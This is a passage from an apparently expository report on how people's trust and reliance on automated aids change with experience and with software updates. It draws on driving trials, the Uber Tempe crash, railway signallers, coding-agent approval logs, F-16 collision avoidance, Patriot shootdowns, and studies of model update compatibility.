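A researcher can separate the two declines by measuring the same operator early and late in a shift, and again months later. Suppose the crew member detects 80% of inserted test targets at the start of a shift and 65% two hours later. Six months later, she detects 60% at the start and 45% after two hours. Rest might recover the 15 points she loses during each shift, but it would not recover the 20 she has lost over six months. If her commander saw only the final 45%, he might shorten her watches, which would not address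 the larger, six-month decline.

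## Weeks and months of use in cars, railway control rooms and software work

Partly self-driving cars allow much longer studies than the laboratory does, because researchers can lend one to a volunteer for several weeks and film the trips. The driver stays responsible and is supposed to watch the road throughout.

### Four weeks with a borrowed car

*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a trial that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Twenty volunteers each drove a borrowed car for a month. Ten had a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The other ten had a Volvo S90 that also offered Pilot Assist, which adds steering to keep the car in its lane. Drivers using Pilot Assist are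 meant to keep their hands on the wheel, and the car warns them if they don't.

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) counted how often drivers handled a phone or the car's controls, or took both hands off the wheel. Highways News reported that drivers at first did these things about as often with automation as without it. In the last two weeks they did them more often when using automation, especially Pilot Assist. By then Pilot Assist users were more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually, according to Ian Reagan, quoted in SlashGear's *Turns Out, We Can't Be Trusted To Use High-Tech Car Assistance Tech*.

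Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, went back to the ten Volvo drivers (now group A) and added two groups, of ten (B) and nine (C), who drove the same two Volvos in later months. Analysts coded video from highway driving above 25 mph and this time also counted eating, grooming and reading as distractions. The table compares weeks 1–2 with weeks 3–4.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
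|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with Pilot Assist, whole group | 1.6 → 1.0 | 2.4 → 0.6 | 18.0 → 7.9 |
| Time distracted, with Pilot Assist | 5.7% → 18.8% | 7.4% → 24.7% | 31.8% → 33.7% |
| Time distracted, driving manually | 12.1% → 16.8% | 12.8% → 9.6% | 15.2% → 18.7% |
| Both hands off, with Pilot Assist | 0.5% → 6.2% | 0.1% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 2.0% |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the second fortnight they were more distracted. Reagan and colleagues report these changes as odds, meaning the share of time a driver spends on a behaviour divided by the share spent not doing it. The odds of distraction with Pilot Assist rose by a factor of about 3.3 in group A, just short of statistical significance, and 4.4 in group B, which was significant. Group A's odds of driving with both hands off the wheel rose by a factor of 9.6. Group B's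 drivers almost never let go of the wheel, but they ate and groomed far more. Group C's drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start, and this did not change significantly.

The percentages for groups A and B come from very little driving. Group A's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined hour in the last two weeks, so 6.2% of that time is under four minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the 9.6-fold increase is 2.7 to 33. Group B's total over the same two weeks was about 36 minutes.

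Both groups also used Pilot Assist less in the second half, which could raise the percentages even if nobody behaved differently while using it. Suppose one driver is distracted for 2% of her time with the aid and another for 20%, and each uses it for an hour. Together they are distracted for 11% of the time. If the careful driver then stops using the aid, the figure rises to 20%. Reagan and colleagues think cautious drivers who tried Pilot Assist and gave it up probably widened the gap between driving with it and without it.

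It is unclear why group C was distracted from the beginning, because several things changed at once. Two software updates had made the automated steering drop out less often and the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent. Group C's training emphasised the systems' benefits, whereas the earlier groups had heard more about their limits. The researchers had also changed their recruitment rule from days of commuting to miles of highway driving.

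Hours of use may explain part of the difference. Over four weeks, the average driver in groups A and B used Pilot Assist for 16 to 18 minutes in total. Group C averaged two hours in the first fortnight alone, so a typical driver there would have passed the other groups' four-week total in about two days. If drivers relax after a certain amount of use, most of group C's change would have happened too early for a comparison of fortnights to detect. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) make a similar suggestion in the published version of the follow-up, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. They suggest that plenty of driving on roads where the system works well may bring on distraction sooner. Plotting distraction against hours of use instead of weeks would be a first test.

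### Six to eight weeks, with mixed results

The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023) reports on 30 drivers who had never used vehicle automation. Each took home one of five partly automated cars and commuted in it for six to eight weeks while cameras recorded continuously. Before and after this period, they drove an easy and a demanding stretch of highway, with and without automation, while responding to a simple signal. Slow responses indicate a high mental workload.

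Some of the results fit growing complacency. The cars issued more warnings as the weeks went by, which the researchers read as a sign of more relaxed monitoring. Drivers also said they had become more comfortable not watching the automation closely. On the easy highway, their workload with the automation on was lower after the weeks of practice than before.

Other results don't fit so well. Drivers had a higher workload with automation than without it, and the researchers suggest the drivers may have been paying more attention to their surroundings. That would match groups A and B in the Volvo trial, whose drivers were less distracted with Pilot Assist during their first two weeks. But supervising the automation while watching the road is extra work, so a higher workload doesn't prove drivers watched the road better.

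Drivers also did more unrelated tasks as the weeks passed, but the increase was no larger with automation than without it. They may simply have got used to the car. Familiarity with the car cannot explain the change in group B of the Volvo trial, where distraction more than tripled with Pilot Assist but fell slightly in manual driving. It might explain part of the change in group A, where distraction rose both with and without Pilot Assist. Researchers who filmed drivers only while the automation was on would have attributed the whole increase to the automation.

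Drivers used the automation for a fairly steady share of the time, more than 70%, and used it less when driving was harder. Trust did not appear to influence how attentive they were while using the automation, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Trust and checking had also diverged in the laboratory.

Both studies recorded distraction and workload, but not whether drivers caught the car's errors. Working automation might even make a distracted driver safer, though Reagan and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated this. The danger comes when the automation fails without warning, which seldom happens in a few hours of highway driving.

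### The test car in Tempe

One such failure happened on the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona. A test car that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary. She had worked for Uber since June 2017 and had completed that route 73 times with the system driving.

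The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the trip from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking by one second to limit false alarms, and not to brake hard when it could no longer prevent a crash. Avoiding the crash then depended on the operator, who had looked down six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash.

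She had spent 34% of the trip's moving time looking down at the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes earlier. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction. A streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

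About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. This shows she could respond promptly when warned. The car in the German simulator also warned drivers of its malfunctions. Operators who have learned to wait for a warning have no protection when the system fails without giving one.

The NTSB calls her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Her 73 runs make that plausible, but the glance figures cover only one trip, so they cannot show that her attention had declined with experience. She may have watched shows from her first solo shift. Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in its test cars about five months earlier. That left no one else in the car to keep watch or remind her of her duties, and she had to log events as well as watch the road. A change in her behaviour could have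 come from working alone as much as from growing used to the system.

Uber could have found out from the cameras already in its cars, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. The company usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation, so the figure does not measure how common phone use was. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

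The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, agrees that dozens of routine runs made a loss of vigilance inevitable, but argues that the board should therefore not have put the operator first. He thinks calling this "complacency" places the fault in a person's mind. His objection is strongest on the question of blame, because if most people would stop watching after 73 uneventful runs, replacing the operator would have done little for safety. But the crash alone cannot show what most people would do, since investigators studied her because someone died, and she may not have been typical.

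### Signallers who step in before the automation

Railway signallers in Britain have far longer experience with their aid, Automatic Route Setting, which has run on parts of the network for decades. It sets train routes from the timetable and selects which late trains should go first. Signallers watch it and can block it on a section of track or set a route themselves before it does. They often intervene like this but rarely switch the system off altogether.

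In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed experienced signallers in four control centres for 90 minutes each. They recorded whether each person was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated, such as making tea or reading a newspaper. They used a questionnaire to measure several dimensions of trust. Signallers divided their time very differently even when conditions at their workstations were much alike. Groups that differed in how much they intervened, or in how much time they spent on unrelated activities, also differed in some dimensions of trust.

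Laboratory studies usually find that trust depends most on how reliable and competent an aid is. Among the signallers, understanding the system was the strongest dimension of trust. A likely reason is that the automation has to be highly reliable to be in service at all. If all signallers see roughly the same good performance, reliability can't explain much of the difference in their trust, but they can still differ in how well they predict what the automation will do. The automation doesn't show which route it will set next, so a signaller has to know from experience when to step in.

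A single 90-minute observation cannot show how anyone's trust developed. Signallers may have come to trust the automation because they understood it, or felt that they understood it because they trusted it. The study does show that time away from the screen is a poor measure of complacency in a job like this. A signaller who knows which trains will cause trouble might drink tea when it is quiet and still intervene at the right moment.

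### Approving and interrupting AI coding agents

Software developers who use AI coding agents, which write and run code for them, face a similar choice between constant checking and occasional intervention. In late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, required the user's approval before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. They could also interrupt it while it worked.

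Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses usage logs from those months. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

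The rise in interruptions is evidence that experienced users still pay some attention, but it is weak evidence that they catch more errors. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, and the logs don't count that as an interruption. Of the interruptions, 32% were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Among the company's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

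The comparison may also reflect who keeps using the product. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than others to give the agent freedom from the start. The agent also improved during those months, so some of the extra freedom may have been justified.

Supervising by approving every action is less careful than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of careless approval. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused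 was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

This decline happened within single sessions, so it does not show what happens over months of use. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing that an automated check would replace the requests by default in new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions from 14 August 2026.

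If people catch only about one in seven dangerous commands when asked about each, an experienced user who stops approving every step gives up little protection. If she caught two in seven by following the work as a whole, she would be supervising better than before. Users seem to look harder at larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. But a user who interrupts the agent may do so after it has deleted files, which refusing the command would have prevented. Anthropic's logs do not show how many harmful actions users at each level of experience let through, and without that number nobody can tell whether experienced users are directing their attention better or becoming complacent.

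## Military operators and their aids over years of service

Fighter pilots and air-defence crews may work with the same aid for years. Few researchers have studied how their trust in it changes over that time, and the existing studies rely mostly on interviews, accident investigations and old recordings.

### An aid that takes the controls

A fighter pilot can fly a working aircraft into the ground because he is disoriented or has passed out in a hard turn. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is meant to prevent such crashes. When it calculates that a collision is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 G (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot. Earlier systems mainly issued warnings. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that those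 systems were prone to false alarms and that an unconscious pilot could not respond to a warning.

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on aviation safety, traces the development of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System back to at least 1983 and reports "fierce resistance" from pilots. The US Air Force brought the system into the F-16 fleet in September 2014. Pilots can switch it off, so it protects only those who leave it on. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to such safety systems, having an off switch helped pilots trust it.

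Pilots most wanted to avoid a system that took control when nothing was wrong. The developers therefore put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. To find out how late the system could act, they had test pilots fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rate their anxiety. The developers then set the system to act 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a full recovery would still clear the ground.

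They measured this margin in time because the danger at a given height depends on how fast the aircraft is descending. An aircraft sinking at 20 metres per second loses 30 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one diving at 200 metres per second loses 300. A fixed height would trigger the system too early for the first or too late for the second.

### What test pilots reported before fielding

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots who had worked with the system for a median of two and a half years. The pilots were too busy for the planned two-hour interviews, so they filled in an online questionnaire and then had a shorter interview. The researchers also watched test missions and joined pilots at conferences and meals.

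Lyons and colleagues, who interviewed the same group, found that the absence of false alarms contributed most to trust. Pilots also liked the pull-up because it was the manoeuvre they had learned to fly themselves. They trusted the system more because its developers had designed it to prevent up to 98% of past crashes of this kind. Lyons and colleagues and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* both call that figure the system's reliability, but it is closer to a hit rate, because a system could prevent 98% of crashes and still interrupt many safe flights.

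Eleven pilots marked their initial and final trust on a graph of trust against the system's perceived capability, with a diagonal line showing where the two matched. Pilots tended to start below the line and move close to it as they gained experience, but they stayed slightly under it. Koltai and colleagues suggest that test pilots remain a little sceptical because of their training, the danger of trusting too much, or a lack of experience with the system.

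This pattern is consistent with good calibration but doesn't establish it, because the pilots estimated the system's capability themselves. A pilot who greatly overrated the system and trusted it accordingly would also have marked a point on the line. The pilots also recalled their initial trust only after seeing the system work, and people who have changed their minds may exaggerate their initial doubts. With only two points per pilot, the graph could not show whether trust fell sharply and recovered in between.

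Some of the pilots' trust came from other people. They said their high opinion of the system's engineers and managers made them trust it more before they first flew with it, and they trusted a new technology more readily when a fellow pilot presented it. Rumours had the opposite effect, and a pilot could lose trust in the system over a failure that never happened. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that the system did not work, based on the crash of an aircraft that did not have it. Some pilots thought they had flown with the system when they had flown with a different one.

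Some pilots said the system would be good for their colleagues but they would not need it themselves. A pilot with that attitude might switch it off. Others might rely on it too much. Three of the 15 said it would change how they flew, and one reported feeling more comfortable when flying lower with it. The system was meant as a last resort for pilots who were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious, and its designers assumed everyone would otherwise fly as before.

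If the system prevented 98% of crashes, pilots who flew lower would have to get into 50 times as many dangerous situations to crash as often as they would without it. But the 98% refers to past crashes, and pilots who fly differently may get into situations that the system handles badly.

The test pilots also disagreed about a display feature that might encourage such flying. Two chevrons on the pilot's forward display move towards each other as a collision approaches, and meet when the system takes over. They let the pilot anticipate the pull-up or make his own first, but he could also use them to judge how low he can go. Pilots in developmental testing mostly wanted the chevrons off by default, while those in operational testing mostly wanted them on.

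Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment that would compare how low two groups of pilots flew, one with the chevrons and one without. This would measure reliance directly, whereas the interviews could only record what pilots said about it. Koltai and colleagues also warned that people who helped develop a system may view it too favourably, and that pilots without their long experience of it may react differently.

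### Trust in the squadrons

Researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory then planned a four-year field study of how trust developed among operational F-16 pilots, according to the Air Force news article *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015). In the first phase, they planned to visit six bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, as well as several Air National Guard bases. They also sent out a large survey in April 2015.

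*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's results. In semi-structured interviews, the researchers asked pilots how their opinions of the system had developed, how well they understood it, what stories they had heard about it and whether it had changed how they flew. They then looked for themes in the answers. Some factors raised trust and others lowered it, but pilots generally liked and trusted the system.

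In an online survey of 142 operational pilots, only about 12% had experienced an activation. For the rest, a good record meant many flights on which the system did nothing. Those flights are evidence that it rarely interferes, but they give a pilot almost no information about whether it would save him.

Pilots therefore had to learn about saves from others. Lachance reports that the system's first credited save was of an F-16 over Syria in February 2015. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that trains and equips its fighter units, describes an instructor who watched his student pass out in a turn of more than 8 G. The student's aircraft was diving, less than four seconds from impact, when it rolled upright, climbed and levelled off. An account like this can change many pilots' trust at once, including those who have never seen the system act.

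A few saves are persuasive, but they are weak statistical evidence. The ASASI slides, which the Air Force cleared for release in May 2017, list four confirmed saves. Even if those were the only four emergencies the system had faced, a true success rate of 47% would give it about a 5% chance of succeeding in all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Four saves alone would therefore not rule out that it failed about half the time. Flight tests and analyses of past crashes are much better reasons to expect a high success rate.

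The stories are also one-sided, because pilots saved by the system can tell their squadrons about it, but pilots who crash because it failed to act usually die. Interviews with surviving pilots will therefore contain more saves than misses, unless researchers compare them with accident records. Pilots survive nuisance activations and can complain about them, so other pilots may hear about nearly every false alarm but only about the misses that an investigation identifies.

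Asking pilots in the squadrons for their opinions repeatedly over several years should give a better picture of how those opinions change than asking once what they remember. But even pilots who answer honestly may not notice that they have begun to fly a little lower or to rely on the chevrons.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The developers of Auto-GCAS expected pilots to distrust it. By contrast, after the two friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003, the US Army found that its Patriot air-defence units trusted their automation too much. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), a paper on automation and nuclear weapons, notes that in both cases people had the final say over firing but trusted a wrong identification from their automated radar systems.

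According to the same paper, Army investigators found that automation bias was widespread in the Patriot community, which had a culture of "trusting the system without question". Army researchers later described operators' trust as "unwarranted and uncritical".

The investigators' finding describes how Patriot crews behaved as a community. Calling their trust unwarranted is also a judgement about calibration, which depends on how often the system's identifications were right in the conditions of that war. The two shootdowns show that the system could be badly wrong, but not how often it was wrong. Neither statement traces how any one operator's trust had changed before the war.

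The word "culture" suggests that operators may not have needed long personal experience to become complacent. The crew member in the earlier example stopped checking because she had seen months of correct labels. A new soldier in a unit that never questions its equipment could stop checking on his first day, because his instructors and colleagues don't check. The habit would then rest on the unit's experience rather than his own, and it could outlast everyone who had seen the aid's apparent success. Replacing a complacent crew would not solve the problem, because the new crew would learn the same habit.

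Training can also create trust that is justified in exercises but not in war. The imaginary radar aid described earlier flagged 90% of hostile tracks and about 2% of harmless ones. The table shows how often its alerts would be right at three different proportions of hostile tracks.

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in an exercise full of attackers | 98% |
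| 1% | 31% |
| 0.1%, when nearly all aircraft are friendly or civil | 4% |

A crew trained only in the first sky would learn that an alert is almost always right. If it then deployed in the third, 24 alerts in 25 would be wrong, even though the equipment had not changed. The figures are invented and do not describe Patriot, but they show how crews could learn the right level of trust in training and then trust the aid far too much in the field. To practise questioning the aid, crews would need exercises with many friendly aircraft and a few false alerts.

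An operator may also fire on an identification he doubts, because he and the people he is protecting may die if he holds fire and the track is a real missile. Patriot crews had reason to fear this after their system failed to engage a missile in 1991. The investigators' evidence of a wider culture makes misplaced trust the more likely explanation, but the decision to fire does not prove it.

### An aircraft that flies with or without a pilot

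In Canada, the company Ribbit fitted a two-seat light aeroplane with a system that could taxi, take off, fly a route and land by itself. A safety pilot on board could disengage the system with a switch, and a remote pilot could take over from the ground. Test crews gathered about 200 hours of data between 2021 and 2023, in summer and winter and in strong crosswinds. They flew to develop and demonstrate the aircraft, not to study trust.

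Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, later used the recordings for that purpose. Three test engineers and two test pilots from the campaign watched cockpit videos alongside flight displays and graphs of the aircraft's movements. They then estimated how much they had trusted the system at each moment, from 0 (no trust) to 1 (absolute trust). They also estimated a threshold, the level of trust below which they would have intervened rather than let the system continue.

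The threshold changed more than trust did in several phases of flight. The threshold was very low while the aircraft taxied slowly. It rose during take-off as speed, vibration and workload increased, and the pilot kept a hand over the switch. A sudden nose-down movement just after lift-off caused distrust even when the movement was safe. The threshold fell once the aircraft had climbed high enough to recover from a stall or engine failure. It rose fastest and reached its highest level during landing, then returned to its taxiing level once the aircraft had left the runway.

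Trust grew slowly during the long middle part of the flight, where the system always flew more smoothly than the test pilot and kept closer to its path. The crew probably had some trust in the system beforehand from using ordinary autopilots, though that experience may also have raised their expectations.

Some interventions had little to do with safety. Pilots sometimes taxied by hand because they were impatient with the system, which accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot. The engineers thought the system was working as it should. Another kind of test required moving the controls rapidly back and forth to measure the aircraft's stability. Pilots tolerated larger and faster movements when they made them by hand, although they knew the system had finer control.

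A threshold can also turn a gradual change in trust into an abrupt change in reliance. In an invented example, a pilot's trust is 0.70, and his threshold for relying on the system is 0.30 for taxiing, 0.60 for cruising and 0.80 for landing. He lets the system taxi and cruise but takes over at every landing. If his trust rises by 0.01 a month, his behaviour stays the same for ten months. In the eleventh month his trust passes 0.80 and he stops taking over. Someone who saw only that switch might think his trust had jumped, although it had risen by the same 0.01 as in every other month.

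The Canadian results illustrate this explanation but do not test it well. Participants estimated their trust partly from the number and timing of the disengagements they saw on the recordings, so it is unsurprising that their estimates fell below the threshold when somebody disengaged the system. To test the explanation, researchers would need trust ratings that did not depend on what the pilot did next.

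The published curves also cover sample stretches of single flights, so they show how trust changed between take-off and landing but not how a pilot's trust changed from 2021 to 2023. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody recorded trust at the time and that their approach cannot produce detailed numerical predictions. The campaign had only two pilots, too few to show how much pilots differ. Ribbit employs several of the researchers. Its engineers were also tuning the system during the campaign, so a pilot's trust could have risen because the system improved.

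### Years of use without a record of reliance

In all three cases, operators trusted or distrusted the aid before they had much experience of it. F-16 pilots had heard about the aid's engineers and its supposed failures, Patriot crews joined a community that trusted its equipment, and the Canadian crews knew other autopilots. The trust models can represent this only through their starting values. An aid that seldom acts gives operators little new evidence, so their initial trust or distrust may influence them for years.

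None of the cases includes regular measurements of how the same operators used the aid. For F-16 pilots, such a record would show month by month whether each pilot left the system on and how low he flew. For a Patriot crew, it would show how often they questioned an identification, including correct ones. Counting only the fatal errors leaves out the times a crew checked and was right to fire.

The Canadian recordings come closest, since they contain disengagements over three years. Researchers could check whether each pilot took over less often per landing as they gained experience. They would need to compare flights in similar winds and with the same software version, and to exclude takeovers required by the test plan.

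## What happens to trust when the aid is updated or retrained

Ribbit's engineers were still changing the aircraft's software while its test crews were learning how far they could depend on it. An operator learns about an aid from the version she has used. After months with a classifier, she may know that it labels small drones badly and airliners well, so she checks the drones but not the airliners. A new version could label many more tracks correctly and still get some airliners wrong, and she would miss those errors because she no longer checks airliners.

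*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) and a shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, examine how updating an aid affects people who have learned when to trust it. In their example, a doctor uses an aid that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on the elderly. Because the doctor doesn't know about this change, she may make worse decisions about elderly patients than before.

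### Compatibility between versions

Bansal and colleagues measure how well a new version preserves the old one's successes with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. Suppose an old image classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 images and its replacement is right on 900, but 60 of the replacement's 100 errors are on images the old version got right.

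| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Compatibility is 740/800, or 92.5%. An operator who knew exactly where the old version failed would check those 200 images and correct every error. If she checks the same images after the update, she corrects the 40 errors that remain there, makes 160 unnecessary checks and misses the 60 new errors, even though the aid now makes half as many errors overall. An operator who never checked anything would miss 100 errors instead of 200.

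Most operators are somewhere in between. If an operator catches a share k of the old version's errors and doesn't change her habits, 200(1 − k) errors get through before the update and 60 + 40(1 − k) after it. More errors get through after the update if k is above 62.5%, and the increase is largest for the operators who know the old version best.

A score of 92.5% is only about 2.5 percentage points higher than it would be if the two versions' errors were unrelated. In that case, the new version would be right on about 90% of the old version's successes, because it is right on 90% of all images. The score also counts every new error equally, although an error does little harm on an image the operator checks anyway. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define local compatibility, which requires the new version to be right wherever the old version was right and a particular user trusted it.

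### A better aid that made people do worse

To test the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues had online workers decide whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its answer also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to use the result of each decision to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

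Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. One group received a compatible update, after which Marvin made errors only on objects it had already been getting wrong, for example on small blue squares only. Another group received an incompatible update, after which Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. Workers did better after the compatible update. After the incompatible update, they did worse than they would have done with the old version, until they learned the new error pattern and their performance levelled off again.

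Keeping an old habit can cost a worker money. A worker who knew the old pattern perfectly would accept 80% of the objects and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. If all the errors of the 85% version fell on objects she had learned to accept, the same habit would earn her only 0.2 cents per object. She would earn more, an average of 1 cent, by ignoring what she had learned and accepting every object.

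Workers in the game could relearn quickly because Marvin's errors followed a simple rule and they saw the result each time. An air-defence crew may never learn what most of its tracks really were, so its old habits could last much longer.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how compatible a model is with its predecessor after ordinary retraining. They trained models to predict reoffending, loan default or death in hospital, using 200 past cases for the first model and 5,000 for its replacement. The replacement was always better overall, but average compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%, depending on the task and type of model. At 40%, the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. These scores may be unusually low, since a model trained on 200 cases is crude and a mature aid would probably change less between versions.

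### Training methods that limit new errors

A standard training procedure has no preference for keeping old successes. It reduces a loss, L, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse, and L doesn't depend on what the previous version did. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

new loss = L + λ · D

The new version is trained to minimise L + λD, where L is the ordinary training loss and D is an added penalty. D equals L on cases the old version got right and zero on all others, and the developer chooses the weight λ. With λ = 2, an error on a case the old version got right counts three times as much as the same error elsewhere. Another method that was tried rewards the new version for imitating the old one, but this also pushes it to copy the old version's mistakes. A stricter form rewards imitation only where the old version was right.

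In the three prediction tasks, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy much more. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the operators. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the penalty produces a classifier that gets 890 right instead of 900 but makes 20 new errors instead of 60. An operator who checks nothing would let through 110 errors instead of 100, while one who knows all the old version's failures would let through 20 instead of 60. In this example, the more compatible version is better for any operator who catches more than a fifth of the old version's errors.

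A developer could also adapt the penalty to each user's experience, as *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes. In a test on data grouped by household role, the eight variants changed the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by between −6.4% and +10.2% on average. One variant improved it by 71.9% for the group labelled "wife" but worsened it by 20.7% for the group labelled "own-child". Personalisation would also give members of the same crew aids that fail in different situations, making it harder for them to warn one another.

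### Aids that get steadily better or worse

An operator may also need to notice that an aid's overall reliability has changed. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people judge, over 300 trials, which of two colours dominated an image, with advice from an aid. Trust fell in the group whose aid went from 100% to 50% reliability, but it also fell in the group whose aid improved from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, the aid improved from 70% to 100% and trust rose.

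The researchers' laboratory at Dalhousie University suggests that people who began with the 50% aid soon decided its advice was not worth considering and stopped assessing it. They received no feedback on their answers, so they had little chance to notice the improvement. Disuse blocks recovery after a failure in a similar way, but here the advice stayed on the screen.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) repeated the design with 80 people and measured how they used the advice. Participants answered, saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. After every 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose by ten points for one group and fell by ten points for the other. Trust did not change detectably in either group. Dependence, the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer, moved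 in opposite directions in the two groups, but by only two or three percentage points per block, and neither group's trend was statistically significant by itself.

The accuracy of people's final answers followed the aid's reliability much more clearly, but this says little about whether they noticed the change. If someone is right with probability q without help, the aid is right with probability r, and she switches in a constant share s of disagreements, her final accuracy is

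(1 − s) · q + s · r

With q at 65% and s at one half, her accuracy rises from 57.5% to 82.5% as the aid's reliability rises from 50% to 100%, although her behaviour never changes. Performance can therefore rise and fall with the aid's reliability simply because people keep taking some of its advice, good or bad.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave another 80 people the correct answer after every trial. Trust again stayed flat, although this feedback should help people notice a change in the aid. Trust was higher throughout in the group that started with the perfect aid. By the last block that group had an aid no better than a coin toss and the other group had a perfect one, yet the gap showed no sign of reversing. The reported test may overstate how certain the gap is, because it seems to treat each person's ratings in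 different blocks as coming from different people.

In the group whose aid got worse, performance depended more on the aid's reliability. Holland and Neyedli suggest that these people formed a good opinion of the aid early and then stopped examining its advice critically. If so, feedback did not stop them from relying too much on an aid that was getting worse.

### People who did notice the change

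Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, a reanalysis of three experiments with 240 students. The students classified ships on a maritime display, saw whether the aid had been right, and estimated the chance that its next classification would be correct. When the aid's reliability changed without warning, their estimates on average moved towards the new level, but they lagged behind and never fully reached it.

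The model that fitted best overall updates an estimate after each result:

new estimate = old estimate + α · (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The model keeps a slow estimate, with α around 0.03 in many conditions, and a fast estimate, with α often above 0.3. It normally uses the slow estimate and switches to the fast one after a large surprise. Suppose an operator's estimate is 60% when an update raises the aid's reliability to 90%. The slow estimate alone would reach about 81% after 40 results. If the operator had already seen 3,000 results at 60%, the running tally described earlier would hardly move, because it gives old results the same weight as new ones. That kind of tally was the best model for very few of the students.

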